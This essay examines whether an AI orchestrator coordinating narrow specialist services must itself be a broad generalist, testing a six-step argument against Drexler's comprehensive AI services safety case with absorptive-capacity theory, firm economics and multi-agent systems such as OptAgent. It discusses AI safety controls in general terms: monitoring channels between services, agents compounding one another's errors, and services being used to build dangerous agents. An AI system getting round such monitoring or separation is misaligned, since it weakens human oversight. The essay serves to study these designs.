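# Absorptive capacity and the breadth of knowledge needed to orchestrate specialized AI services

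## What an orchestrator does and why its breadth matters for safety

An orchestrator is the part of an AI system that splits a large task, hands the pieces to more specialized programs and combines their results. Engineers have built orchestrators for uses such as running buildings and mines. One proposal for safe advanced AI is to get broad capability from many narrow systems without ever building a single broad one. Whether this can work depends partly on how much knowledge the orchestrator needs of the fields it coordinates. According to one theory from the study of companies, a firm can use outside knowledge only if it already has related knowledge. If the same is true of orchestrators, running the narrow systems would require building a broad one.

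*OptAgent* (Jiang, Xu and Dong, 2026) presents a system that answers building managers' questions about changes such as a cooling upgrade, and follows one example from start to finish. A manager asks how energy use, running cost, comfort and flexibility would change if the cooling plant's coefficient of performance (the heat it moves per unit of electricity) rose to 4.5 and the battery grew to 20 kilowatt-hours. The manager then asks what cooling the rooms by an extra 2°C for two hours in advance would add, with the upgrade in place. The system has one orchestrator, 11 specialist agents and 72 tools for answering these questions.

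Most of those parts are language models with software around them. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word from vast amounts of text, and gains broad knowledge by doing so. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as an AI system that observes an environment and acts on it, often toward a specified goal. A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it usually makes a tool call, in which it writes out the name of a tool and its input values, an ordinary program runs the tool, and the result comes back to the model. Each tool has a name, a description and a schema, which is a machine-readable list of the inputs it accepts.

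A specialized service is an AI system or software tool that performs one bounded kind of task on request, so OptAgent's specialist agents and its tools both count. A generalist model is a single model competent across many fields, as the leading language models are. The categories can overlap. Each OptAgent specialist runs on a general-purpose language model, and a configuration file makes it a specialist by fixing its role and the tools it may use, which narrows its assignment but not the underlying model's abilities.

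The orchestrator first divides the manager's question into parts. The manager never mentions a baseline, but answering "how would this change?" requires one. OptAgent ran three simulations: the building as it stood, the building with the new equipment, and the building with the new equipment and the pre-cooling. It had to save the original configuration before changing anything so that it could compare the results against it.

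The orchestrator then has to choose which agents and tools to use. One specialist agent handles the cooling plant, another handles the battery, and a third compares the runs. Jiang and colleagues had the orchestrator choose in two passes, because including the schemas of all 72 tools would make its instructions much longer. In the first pass, it gets little more than the names of the agents and tools and makes a rough plan. In the second, it gets full schemas for only the tools it picked. An optional function also lets it detect when no agent covers a request and write the configuration for a new one.

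Briefing means turning a phrase like "upgraded to 4.5" into the right number in the right field, and saying what should come back and how to check it. The designer decides how much of this the orchestrator does. In OptAgent's decentralized mode, the orchestrator sets only the order of the steps, the agent for each and the expected outcome, and the specialists choose their own tools and settings. This moves some of the needed knowledge from the orchestrator to the specialists.

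Judging is harder to define. Suppose the old plant had a coefficient of performance of 3. The electricity needed for cooling is the heat removed divided by the coefficient, so going from 3 to 4.5 should cut it by a third. If a simulation reported a cut of four-fifths, the orchestrator should be suspicious. Pre-cooling is trickier because it can raise energy use and still lower the bill if it shifts consumption into cheaper hours. An orchestrator that mistook this for a contradiction would reject a correct answer. Telling these cases apart takes some physics and some knowledge of electricity tariffs.

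In a hypothetical example from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads a bar chart and reports demand of 105,000 units instead of 10,500. A purchasing agent then uses the figure without checking it and orders materials for all 105,000. Reid and colleagues add that when a central orchestrator delegates to specialists, the specialists generally cannot see the whole task, so a weakness in the orchestrator becomes a bottleneck for the whole system. OptAgent's benchmark of about 4,000 runs scores accuracy only on the plan, the agents, the tools and the input values, so these scores would not show whether the orchestrator could catch a specialist's mistake.

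Last, the orchestrator combines the results into a summary for the manager. Energy, cost, comfort and flexibility are measured in different units and may conflict, so even a short summary involves judging which numbers matter.

Some designers try to limit what the orchestrator does. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) presents an orchestrator for a mine's control room that has no domain analytics of its own. It reads each specialist agent's description and schema to decide which to call, delegates the work, and writes an answer that cites the chain of calls behind it. The design shows that other agents can do the analytics, but it doesn't show whether the orchestrator could do its job while knowing nothing about mining.

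### Drexler's services model

Much early writing on advanced AI described a single agent, an artificial general intelligence (AGI), that could do any intellectual task, improve itself and pursue goals in the world. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) started instead from how engineers make AI systems. Their research and development yields products that perform tasks for a client, who may be a person or another program. Drexler called these products services. Examples include translation, aircraft design and theorem proving. Large services use smaller ones, and some services only coordinate others. When no service fits a new task, another service develops one that does. Together, these services could do everything people expect of an AGI without any one system doing it all. Drexler named this model comprehensive AI services (CAIS).

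The hope is that many narrow AI services will be safer than one broad agent, even if together they can do the same things. Rohin Shah's summary of *Reframing Superintelligence* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time. A translator built that way does not need a long-range plan, however good its translations get. Engineers can test each service separately, limit the information that reaches it, monitor the channels between services and have independent services check one another. A single self-modifying agent offers fewer such controls because its skills and goals are combined in one opaque system. Drexler did not treat dividing the work this way as a guarantee of safety. He saw no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warned that people could use the services to build dangerous agents.

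Critics doubted the coordinating part of this picture from the start. Richard Ngo had discussed the model with Drexler several times and remained skeptical of many of its conclusions. One of his worries, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), was that combining bounded modules to do well at new tasks would itself require a broad understanding of the world. In Shah's reading of deep learning's history, systems trained as one piece end up beating systems assembled from parts, so he expected a unified agent to outperform the services once somebody could build one.

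Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Distributional AGI Safety* that general intelligence may first appear as a patchwork of narrower agents. In their example, an orchestrator produces a financial report by having one agent find news and company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyze the trends, and then writing the summary itself. The group can do financial analysis even though no single agent in it can. They think a network of agents could become generally intelligent gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduces a smarter orchestrator. They attribute the general capability to the network as a whole, whereas the argument below attributes much more of it to the orchestrator.

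### The argument in six steps

Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal introduced the idea of absorptive capacity in 1990. It is a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, assimilate it and apply it, and in their account it depends on the related knowledge the firm already has. Applied to orchestrators, the idea yields this argument:

1. Using outside knowledge requires prior related knowledge.
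2. Orchestrating specialized services is a way of using outside knowledge.
3. The services span many fields, so the orchestrator needs prior knowledge related to many fields.
4. A system with that knowledge is a broadly capable generalist.
5. The safety case for keeping services separate depends on there being no such generalist.
6. So the safety case fails.

Nobody appears to have published this argument, which joins research on how firms learn with research on how AI systems divide labor. On the AI side, Ngo's worry about combining modules comes close to steps 3 and 4. On the firm side, the nearest work is probably by Pedota (2026), in *Minds and machines*, who mapped the research on AI and knowledge in firms and then interviewed experts across eight firms built around AI. Pedota studies how AI changes the way a firm absorbs knowledge, but does not consider an AI orchestrator that absorbs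 knowledge from other AI systems.

Pedota's work also casts doubt on step 1. The theory of absorptive capacity relies on the psychology of human learning, in which people take in new ideas by linking them to ideas they already hold. Pedota argues that AI turns data into knowledge by finding statistical patterns and doesn't need such links. If so, a finding about people and firms may not apply to an orchestrator. But a language model can only interpret an unfamiliar report using what it learned in training, so prior knowledge may matter for machines too, through a different mechanism, though this needs to be tested on them.

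Step 2 is open to some doubt, though it looks true almost by definition. The orchestrator in the cooling example has to recognize which service is worth calling and apply the result, but it does not have to assimilate the simulator's methods as a firm assimilates a technology it plans to build on. If using a service differs from absorbing the knowledge behind it, the theory may cover only part of what orchestrators do.

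Drexler had already rejected something close to step 3. Running a chemical-processing business takes organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations, and he argued that managing across these tasks has only "limited overlap" with the knowledge central to each. This was an observation about how real work clusters, and he gave no measurements. Even if he was right, a limited overlap with every field could add up to a lot of knowledge once there are hundreds of services. Step 3 also assumes a single orchestrator. Drexler expected high-level services to delegate to narrower ones, which would delegate in turn, and Tomašev and colleagues allow that a patchwork might need no central orchestrator. In either case, the knowledge could be divided among components so that none holds all of it.

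The move from step 3 to step 4 goes from knowing about many fields to being capable in them, but someone who can see that a one-third cut in electricity is plausible cannot necessarily design a chiller. Drexler gives the example of a superb translator who might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history and engineering and still do nothing except translate. Most orchestrators in today's systems are generalist language models. Jiang and colleagues tried five models in the role, from one with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) up to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and all five were general-purpose. This doesn't show that the job requires a generalist, because engineers may choose one for its low price and availability.

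Much of step 5 depends on how the safety case is understood. A broad orchestrator breaks the case if it rests on no component being broad enough to plan and act across many fields, but might leave much of it intact if it rests on bounded tasks and channels that people can watch. Regardless of breadth, separation would never have been enough by itself, because, as Reid and colleagues point out, agents that are safe individually may not be safe together, since they can pass errors along or reinforce one another's mistakes.

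In step 6, a failed safety case removes one reason for thinking a system safe, but it does not show that the system is dangerous. Whoever runs the system would then need to find another reason, perhaps in how the orchestrator was trained or in what its operators allow it to do.

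## How prior knowledge limits what a firm can use from outside

Step 1, that using outside knowledge requires prior related knowledge, rests first on evidence about how individuals learn. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, drew on research suggesting that the more someone knows about a subject, the more easily they can take in new information about it and use that information later.

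Cohen and Levinthal cite an experiment by Anderson, Farrell and Sauers with students learning the programming language LISP. Students who had already learned Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than those learning their first programming language, partly because they better understood what various programming concepts meant. In a related study, Pirolli and Anderson found that almost all students wrote new programs by analogy with example programs, and that their success depended on how well they understood why the examples worked. Cohen and Levinthal also cite Lindsay and Norman's suggestion that people can take in knowledge but use it poorly because they lack the context to understand it.

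This research shows that prior knowledge makes learning more effective, but not that it is necessary, since the students who started with LISP learned it too. The psychology therefore supports a weaker premise than step 1, which uses the word "requires". If prior knowledge merely helps, an orchestrator that knows little about a field may still get something from a service in that field, and what matters is how much it loses by knowing little.

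Psychologists also disagreed about why practice at one learning task improves performance on the next. One explanation was that people get better at learning itself, but William Estes suspected that they had accumulated more knowledge and so had less left to learn. On his account, being a good learner in general would not make up for knowing nothing about a particular field.

### From people to firms

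A firm's absorptive capacity depends partly on what its employees know. It also depends on getting knowledge from where it enters the firm to where someone can use it, which may be several departments away. Cohen and Levinthal therefore looked at how knowledge moves inside a firm as well as how it gets in.

A firm uses prior knowledge in different ways to recognize, assimilate and apply outside knowledge. To recognize its value, the firm has to judge early results, and expertise in the field helps it predict which of them will matter commercially. To assimilate it, the firm may need someone to translate it into terms that colleagues can follow, often a gatekeeper (a person or unit that monitors outside knowledge for the organization). To apply it, the firm also has to know about itself, including its routines and the problems it wants to solve.

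Because so much of this knowledge is specific to the firm, absorptive capacity is hard to buy. A firm can hire experts, pay consultants or take over another company, but Cohen and Levinthal thought these options would have limited effect when the new knowledge had to fit with the firm's other activities. They cite Lee and Allen, who found considerable delays in integrating new technical staff. An orchestrator might face a similar limit when it asks one service to explain another's results. The explanation would help, but the orchestrator would still have to work out what it meant for the task.

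### Lockout

Absorptive capacity is cumulative because a firm that already has some expertise in a field can add to it easily instead of starting from the beginning. In the extreme case, which Cohen and Levinthal call lockout, a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field may never again be able to use new knowledge from it, however valuable.

They give two reasons. The first is that a firm without expertise does not recognize the signals that the field has become important, so it goes on believing that there is little to gain. A firm therefore needs some absorptive capacity to judge the value of building more. The second is that even if the firm eventually notices, catching up now costs more than keeping up would have, and it may reasonably decide not to try.

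Cohen and Levinthal mention the calculator industry, where several firms left the market when electronic devices replaced electromechanical ones. They also suggest that lockout could explain some cases of "not invented here" syndrome, in which a firm resists ideas from outside. The ideas may be too far from what the firm knows for anyone there to appreciate them. They offer these cases as illustrations and do not test lockout directly. Calculator makers could have failed for other reasons, such as having invested in the wrong factories.

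Research on economic growth gives some reason to doubt that lockout is inevitable. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, review models in which countries behind the technological frontier face two opposing forces. A country far behind makes a bigger jump each time one of its industries catches up, which helps it converge. But the further behind it is, the more skilled workers it needs to catch up at all, so the jumps may come less often. Whether a country converges on the frontier or stagnates depends on which force is stronger.

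The first cause of lockout could also affect an orchestrator. If it knew nothing about a field, it might not notice that a service in that field would help. The second cause looks weaker for machines. A firm needs years to rebuild lost expertise, but engineers can replace an orchestrator's underlying model with a better-informed one if somebody notices the gap.

### A model of how much a firm absorbs

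Cohen and Levinthal (1989), in *Innovation and Learning*, had already put the link between research and absorption into a mathematical model. Economists usually treated research and development as a way of producing new information. Cohen and Levinthal argued that it also makes a firm better at learning from others. In their model, the addition to a firm's technical knowledge, *z*, is

*z* = *M* + *g*(*θR* + *T*)

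Here *M* is the firm's own research and *R* is its rivals' research. Only a share *θ* of the rivals' research becomes available to other firms. *T* is knowledge from outside the industry, such as that from universities and government laboratories. The firm absorbs a fraction *g* of both the available rival research and *T*, where *g* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with *M*.

Suppose a firm does 10 units of research and its rivals do 100, of which 40% spills over. Another 30 units come from outside the industry, so the pool of outside knowledge is 40 + 30 = 70 units. If the firm absorbs a tenth of the pool, it ends up with 10 + 7 = 17 units. If it absorbs half, it gets 45, and if it absorbs everything, it gets 80. The firm's own research is the same in all three cases, so the difference comes from absorption.

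A firm's own research therefore adds to its total in two ways. If an eleventh unit of research raises *g* from 0.50 to 0.52, the firm's total rises from 45 to 11 + 0.52 × 70 = 47.4. Of the 2.4 units gained, 1 comes directly from the extra research and 1.4 comes from absorbing more of what others have done.

The ease of learning, meaning how little prior knowledge a firm needs to absorb a given piece of outside knowledge, determines how strongly *g* depends on *M*. Cohen and Levinthal expected learning to be harder when the knowledge is complex, builds on a long series of earlier findings, belongs to a fast-moving field, or has not been written down explicitly. They expected it to be easier when the source has tailored the knowledge to the firm's needs.

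In the limiting case, learning is so easy that a firm needs no expertise, and *g* no longer depends on *M*. If *g* is 1 for every firm, a firm that does no research still gets the full 70 units from outside, and an eleventh unit of research adds 1 unit to a firm's total. This case matters for orchestrators because step 1 fails here. The theory of absorptive capacity allows for outside knowledge that anyone can use, and engineers may be able to design services whose results are almost that easy to use, just as people use many products without learning how they are made.

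Grünfeld (2001), in *Meet Me Halfway but don't Rush*, uses a formula that separates needing prior knowledge from benefiting from it. In the letters used above, it is

*g* = (*s* + *aM*) / (1 + *aM*)

where *s* is the fraction that a firm absorbs with no research of its own and *a* measures how much its own research helps. Take *a* = 0.1. If *s* is 0, a firm with no research absorbs nothing, and a firm with 10 units of research absorbs half the pool. If *s* is 0.3, those fractions become 30% and 65%. Read strictly, step 1 assumes that *s* is 0. If *s* is well above 0 for most services, an ignorant orchestrator would do worse than an informed one but could still be useful.

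Leahy and Neary (2007), in *Absorptive capacity, R&D spillovers, and public policy*, point out two problems with the 1989 model. The first is that *g*, the fraction of outside research a firm absorbs, depends on the firm's own research but not on how much there is to absorb, so a firm would take in the same fraction of a huge pool as of a tiny one. This makes the model awkward to apply to an orchestrator with hundreds of services, whose main difficulty might be keeping up with them all.

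The other problem is Cohen and Levinthal's assumption that the harder it is to learn, the more an extra unit of research adds to absorption. Leahy and Neary accept this when learning is fairly easy, but it can't hold at every level of difficulty. If outside knowledge is impossible to absorb, a firm's own research makes no difference to how much it absorbs. In Leahy and Neary's version, prior knowledge has its greatest effect at some intermediate level of difficulty, and little effect when absorption is nearly effortless or nearly impossible.

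### Testing the model

Because nobody can observe *g* directly, Cohen and Levinthal looked at research spending. They reasoned that if firms do research partly to learn, they should do more of it where learning is harder. They combined a survey of research managers in American manufacturing with Federal Trade Commission data on sales and research spending from 1975 to 1977. The sample covered 1,719 business units from 318 firms in 151 lines of business.

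The managers had rated how relevant each of 11 scientific fields was to technical progress in their line of business, from 1 to 7. Cohen and Levinthal assumed that basic sciences such as physics are harder for firms to absorb than applied sciences such as metallurgy, because basic scientists do not usually aim their work at a firm's needs. They therefore predicted that the relevance of basic science would raise research spending more than the relevance of applied science would.

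The data fit this prediction. Among the 1,302 business units with research spending above zero, each extra point of relevance for a basic science was associated with an increase in research spending of 0.189% of sales, while each extra point for an applied science was associated with a decrease of 0.080%. The difference was statistically significant under all three estimation methods, including one that also covered units with no research spending.

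They found a similar pattern for sources of knowledge outside the industry. Spending increased most with the importance of university research, followed by that of government laboratories, materials suppliers and equipment suppliers, although not every step in this ranking was statistically significant. A specialized AI service is built to meet clients' requests, so it seems more like an equipment supplier than a university. If the comparison holds, these services are among the outside sources that demand the least prior knowledge.

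The support for absorptive capacity is indirect, because the study measured what firms spent on research, not what they absorbed. It also inferred the ease of learning from the type of science instead of measuring it. Computer science did not fit the pattern, because it counted as an applied science but had an effect on spending similar to that of some basic sciences. Cohen and Levinthal suggested that the field's rapid progress made it harder to keep up with. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result.

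In theory, a strong need for absorptive capacity can go with low research spending as well as high, which is another reason for caution about using spending as evidence. Grünfeld modeled two competing firms whose own research helps them learn from each other. This gives each firm a reason to do more research, but each also knows that its rival will learn from whatever it discovers. When the market is large and a firm's own research strongly improves its learning, both firms in this model cut their research.

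Researchers often find that a firm gets more out of its rivals' research when it does more of its own, and they interpret this as absorption. In *R&D/Returns Causality*, Knott (2008) asks what a firm that does half of an industry's research could learn from rivals that each do 5%. One possible explanation for the finding is that some firms are innately better at research. They would both spend more on it and earn more from it, which would look like absorption even if they learned little from others.

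Some later evidence bears more directly on absorption. Leahy and Neary single out a 1998 study by Wakelin as perhaps the most persuasive. Wakelin used one data set to sort exporting firms into innovators and non-innovators, and a separate one to measure research spillovers. The innovators' exports responded more strongly to the spillovers, as one would expect if doing research helps a firm use other firms' research. But innovators may differ from other firms in many ways, including the innate ability Knott has in mind.

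### What later researchers measured

Researchers have redefined absorptive capacity several times since 1990. In 2002, Shaker Zahra and Gerard George divided it into acquiring, assimilating, transforming and exploiting knowledge. They called the first two potential absorptive capacity and the last two realized absorptive capacity, because a firm can understand an idea without using it. Similarly, an orchestrator could interpret a service's result correctly but leave it out of the final answer.

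Gergana Todorova and Boris Durisin objected in 2007 that this scheme had dropped the first step, recognizing what is valuable. They also argued that transformation is an alternative to assimilation rather than the step after it. A firm assimilates knowledge that fits its existing ways of thinking, but has to transform those ways of thinking when the knowledge doesn't fit. If they are right, prior knowledge can hinder a firm, because it may have to give up part of what it believes before it can use something new.

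So many definitions are in use that it is often unclear what a given study has measured. Volberda, Foss and Lyles (2009), in *Absorbing the Concept of Absorptive Capacity*, cite an earlier review's criticism that researchers had "reified" the concept, taking it for granted without stating their assumptions. Volberda and colleagues add that the field had concentrated on prior knowledge and neglected other possible causes, including a firm's structure and how it rewards its staff. A later dissertation, *Meta-analytic research on absorptive capacity and entrepreneurial engagement*, similarly found that absorptive capacity tends to be more strongly associated with managers' choices than with factors a firm inherits from its past.

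The results depend heavily on how studies measure absorptive capacity. Zou, Ertug and George (2018), in *The capacity to innovate*, pooled the results of 241 studies in a meta-analysis. Some of the studies had surveyed firms about their absorptive capacity, while others had estimated it from archival data, such as research spending as a share of sales. In the pooled correlations below, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

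| Measure of absorptive capacity | Outcome | Pooled correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | Innovation | 0.476 |
| Surveys | Knowledge transfer from other firms | 0.394 |
| Archival data, all studies | Innovation | 0.135 |
| Archival data, firms at one point in time | Innovation | 0.200 |
| Archival data, firms followed over time | Innovation | 0.041 |

A correlation of 0.476 corresponds to about 23% of the variation in innovation between firms, and a correlation of 0.135 to about 2%. The true figure could lie anywhere in between. Surveys may exaggerate the relationship, since a manager who thinks highly of the firm might rate it well on both learning and innovation. Research spending may understate it, since a firm can spend a lot and learn little. The correlation with knowledge transfer is the most relevant to step 1, because an orchestrator's job is closer to using what others know than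 to inventing things. That correlation is fairly strong, but it comes from surveys.

Zou and colleagues also found that older firms did not have more absorptive capacity than younger ones. The correlation with age was −0.040. If absorptive capacity accumulates as Cohen and Levinthal described, it should grow with experience. Perhaps older firms accumulate knowledge but become too rigid to use it.

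*In search of precision in absorptive capacity research* (Song, Gnyawali and colleagues, 2018) separated three things that earlier studies had mixed together: a firm's effort to build knowledge, its existing stock of knowledge, and its internal procedures for spreading knowledge. Absorptive capacity had a positive effect on firms' results overall, but effort, which researchers had measured most often, had the smallest average effect. Step 1 is about the stock of knowledge, so the many studies that use research spending as their measure may understate how much prior knowledge matters.

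More recent meta-analyses also find a positive relationship but differ on where it matters most. *Absorptive capacity in a more (or less) absorptive environment* (Stettler, Moosauer and colleagues, 2024) pooled 145 studies covering 434,985 firms and found that the average effect on innovation was twice as large in low-tech industries as in high-tech ones. The effect was also almost twice as large in the smartphone era as before the internet or in its early years. This suggests that firms gain more, if anything, from being able to make sense of information when more of it is available.

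In the newest meta-analysis, *The Context-Dependent Role Of Innovation As A Mediator Between Firm Capabilities* (2026), Dogru, Gong and colleagues pooled 555 effect sizes from 280 samples. They found that absorptive capacity improves financial performance through innovation, especially in knowledge-intensive industries. The two findings are compatible because Stettler and colleagues looked at whether absorptive capacity leads to innovation, whereas Dogru and colleagues looked at the whole path to financial results. Still, it is hard to predict from them whether an orchestrator needs more prior knowledge for technically advanced services or for simple ones.

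More absorptive capacity is not always better. *Is absorptive capacity the "panacea" for organizational development?* (Pu and Liu, 2023) describes a study of small technology firms in which performance rose with absorptive capacity up to a point and then fell. The study's researchers thought the cost of acquiring knowledge had eventually exceeded its benefits. An engineer deciding how broad to make an orchestrator's knowledge faces a similar trade-off, since larger models usually cost more to run.

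### One generalist or a connected group

Even if step 1 is roughly right, the argument works only if the prior knowledge is in one place. Cohen and Levinthal thought breadth was valuable because firms often cannot tell in advance where useful knowledge will come from. Someone with a varied background is more likely to know something related to whatever turns up. This reason applies less to an orchestrator with a fixed pool of services and a familiar kind of task, because its designers can find out beforehand which fields it will cover.

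Some Japanese companies moved their research staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years at a time. Cohen and Levinthal took the length of these postings as a sign that breadth "cannot be superficial to be effective". This shows what the companies' managers believed, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of long and short postings would be. If they were right, an orchestrator would need to know more than a sentence or two about each field.

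Cohen and Levinthal recommended that people's knowledge overlap partially, so that everyone shares enough to communicate and each person also knows things the others don't. People whose knowledge overlaps completely communicate easily but have nothing new to tell one another, and they may lose touch with ideas from outside. Cohen and Levinthal also counted knowing who knows what as an important kind of knowledge. Someone who can't solve a problem is still useful if they know who can. An orchestrator's list of service descriptions gives it a rough version of this knowledge.

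Overlap in knowledge also matters between firms. In 1998, Peter Lane and Michael Lubatkin studied research alliances between pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies, treating one partner as the student and the other as the teacher. According to Volberda and colleagues, firms reported learning more when their basic scientific knowledge was similar to their partner's. Lane and Lubatkin concluded that absorptive capacity is relative, so the same firm can learn easily from one partner and struggle with another. An orchestrator would likewise have a different absorptive capacity for each service. It might use a battery simulator well and a legal database badly, and a single score for its breadth would hide this difference.

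A gatekeeper is the closest thing in a firm to a central orchestrator, and Cohen and Levinthal were wary of relying on one. When technology is changing quickly and it isn't clear who in the firm could use new knowledge, they thought it better to expose many people to outside information than to send it all through one person. Even when a firm does need a gatekeeper, having a well-informed one isn't enough, because colleagues must have enough background to understand the information the gatekeeper translates for them.

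For these reasons, Cohen and Levinthal concluded that a firm's absorptive capacity depends on the links among people who know different things, not on any single person. This counts against step 3 as it stands, since a firm can have prior knowledge related to many fields even when no individual in it does. But they thought specialists still need some breadth. To integrate complex technology, a firm needs staff who are competent in their own fields and familiar with the firm's needs, procedures and outside relationships, and they wrote that this diversity must exist to some degree "in the same minds".

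Whether an AI system can spread its knowledge in this way depends on how its parts communicate. OptAgent, the system for building managers described earlier, has 11 specialist agents. If every message between them had to pass through the orchestrator, the orchestrator would need some knowledge of all 11 fields, and a twelfth specialist would require it to cover another. If the specialists could exchange messages directly, the cooling agent and the battery agent would need some shared knowledge, but the orchestrator could have less knowledge of both fields. Employees in a firm routinely communicate this way, without going through the chief executive. In an AI system, direct communication requires each specialist to have somewhat broader knowledge than its own job demands, and it gives people who want to monitor the system more channels to watch.

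## When a service can be used without its maker's knowledge

A firm can buy a service without learning how to perform it. This is the most serious theoretical objection to step 2, which applies the theory of absorptive capacity to orchestrating services because it treats orchestration as a way of using outside knowledge.

A chess engine, a program that chooses chess moves, is a clear example. The caller, who may be a person or another program, sends the engine a position and gets back a move, both in standard notation. Engines have been far stronger than any human for years, so a caller who doesn't know how to play can make better moves than the world champion. The caller only needs to know how to write down the position and carry out the move.

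The chess caller has two of the three parts of absorptive capacity. The caller can recognize the engine's value from its record of wins and can apply its moves, but never assimilates any chess, and after a thousand games plays no better than before. This is the limiting case in Cohen and Levinthal's model. Step 2 is therefore not true by definition, and how much this weakens the argument depends on how many services resemble a chess engine.

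### Products in place of education

In 1988 the economist Harold Demsetz considered how specialized knowledge can be useful to people who don't have it. Love's *On the Opportunism-Independent Theory of the Firm* sets out Demsetz's answer. Learning the knowledge themselves would be expensive and lose the savings from specialization. They could buy it as a set of facts, but the valuable part is often an unwritten understanding of why the facts hold, which a seller can't easily transfer under a contract. It is cheaper for those who have the knowledge to tell the others what to do, or as Demsetz put it, "Direction substitutes for education". Specialists can also direct others indirectly, by selling goods that take less information to use than to produce.

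Love describes research on multinational companies that shows how buying knowledge differs from buying goods. A company with a valuable production process could license it to a foreign manufacturer. If the manufacturer knows little about the technology, its costs will be high and it can offer only a low fee, so the company may do better to open its own factory abroad. The manufacturer's lack of prior knowledge hinders licensing the process but would not hinder buying the finished product.

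An AI service can let a buyer use expertise that nobody, including the seller, can put into words. Ide and Talamàs (2023) point out in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* that AI systems learn patterns from examples, even patterns that people cannot reduce to rules, and that firms can then run as many copies of these systems as their computing power allows.

An orchestrator that calls a service is buying a finished product, so this part of Demsetz's account supports the objection, but his point about direction works against it. In the firm he describes, the people giving directions know more than the people receiving them, which is why the directions are worth following. An orchestrator directs specialists that may know far more than it does about their fields, and Demsetz gives no reason to expect good results from that. Engineers could avoid the problem by letting the specialists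 give some of the directions. A cooling specialist might return a list of steps for the orchestrator to carry out, much as a doctor gives a patient a prescription.

Demsetz thought that saving on the cost of knowledge also helps determine the boundaries between firms. On this view, a sensible boundary is the point at which people can use a product they could not have made. An engineer could use the same test to decide where one AI service should end.

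Software engineers have a method for creating such boundaries. In 1972 the computer scientist David Parnas compared two ways of dividing a program into modules, which are parts that programmers can write separately. The program read lines of text, made a version of each line starting with each of its words, and listed all the versions alphabetically. One design had a module for each processing stage. Every module worked directly on the stored text, so changing how the program stored lines meant changing every module. In the design Parnas preferred, a single module handled storage, and the others used it through an interface, a fixed set of requests and replies. The same change affected only the storage module.

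Parnas advised programmers to list the design decisions that were difficult or likely to change, and to hide each one inside its own module. Callers then need to know less, but the designer has to predict which decisions will change and choose an interface that will still work afterward. Some of the knowledge that step 3 assigns to the orchestrator may therefore belong to whoever designed the services. That matters for safety because the argument concerns what a component of the running system can do, and the designers' knowledge doesn't have to be in that system.

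### Coordination by price

Markets coordinate huge numbers of people who know very little about one another's work. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, was struck most by "how little the individual participants need to know" to act correctly. He used the example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, or somebody finds a profitable new use for it, tin becomes more expensive, and tens of thousands of users make do with less or switch to substitutes. Users of the substitutes adjust in turn. Hardly any of them know what caused the shortage, and the cause makes no difference to what they should do.

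A price saves people from knowing about other people's circumstances, but they still have to know their own business. A maker of tin cans who wants to use less tin has to know how thin the coating can get before the food spoils. The price also won't show whether a particular shipment of tin is pure. Similarly, an orchestrator could manage with little knowledge of the services' fields, but it would need to understand its client's task well and have some assurance about the quality of the services' work.

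Hayek's market also has no orchestrator. He wrote that it works as a single market because people's limited fields of vision "sufficiently overlap" for information to travel through many intermediaries. He doubted that a central board could do the same job. Much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as a half-empty ship or an idle machine, and it disappears when condensed into statistics for the board. Hayek therefore wanted the person on the spot to decide. He allowed that a group of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but added that this only shifts the difficulty to choosing the experts.

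His argument therefore supports services that deal with one another directly more than it supports an uninformed orchestrator at the center. Tomašev and colleagues' patchwork is closer to what he had in mind. It has no central orchestrator and would undermine step 3.

### What a manager has to know

The economist Luis Garicano's 2000 model of the firm helps show which coordinators need to know a lot. In the model, no one knows in advance who can solve a given problem. Workers learn to solve the common problems and pass the rest up to a manager, who has learned to solve rarer ones. Economists call this management by exception. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

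Suppose each worker meets one problem per unit of time and solves a share *p* of them, and each question takes *c* units of the manager's time. The number of workers that one manager can serve is

*n* = 1 / (*c*(1 − *p*))

If workers solve 80% of their problems and each question takes 0.1 units of a manager's time, one manager can serve 1/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50 workers. If they solve 95%, the manager can serve 1/(0.1 × 0.05) = 200.

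The manager answers 10 questions per unit of time in both cases. With 50 workers, those questions are a fifth of all the problems, so a manager who couldn't answer any of them would leave a fifth of the work undone. With 200 workers, it would be a twentieth. The manager's ignorance therefore leaves a smaller share of the work undone as the workers improve, although the problems that still reach the manager are the ones that nobody below could solve.

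This manager contributes only knowledge that the workers lack. An orchestrator in that role would need very broad knowledge, because specialists from many fields would send it the problems they couldn't solve. But the hierarchy exists only because it is hard to match problems to the people who can solve them. If every problem arrived with an accurate label, a clerk could forward each one to the right specialist without being able to solve any of them.

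Many AI orchestrators resemble Garicano's workers more than his manager. They receive a request first, handle what they can, and call a better-informed service for the rest. A worker has to know when to ask for help, which usually takes less knowledge than giving it. In Ide and Talamàs's version of the model, when AI can only give advice, the least knowledgeable people tend to benefit most. Ide and Talamàs cite several studies of AI assistance that found the same pattern. This fits poorly with step 1, which implies that people with little prior knowledge would find the advice hardest to use, but those people may have had the most room to improve. Ide and Talamàs also cite studies that found AI complements highly skilled workers and replaces less skilled ones, a result they link to AI that does the routine work itself.

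Later versions of Garicano's model usually put all knowledge on a single scale, so a manager can solve everything a worker can and more. This scale fits a chemist and an accountant poorly, because each knows things the other doesn't. In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2024) give each problem two kinds of difficulty, and a solver needs enough knowledge of each kind to succeed. They mainly discuss a human working with an AI system, but they note that the same model could describe two AI systems with different strengths.

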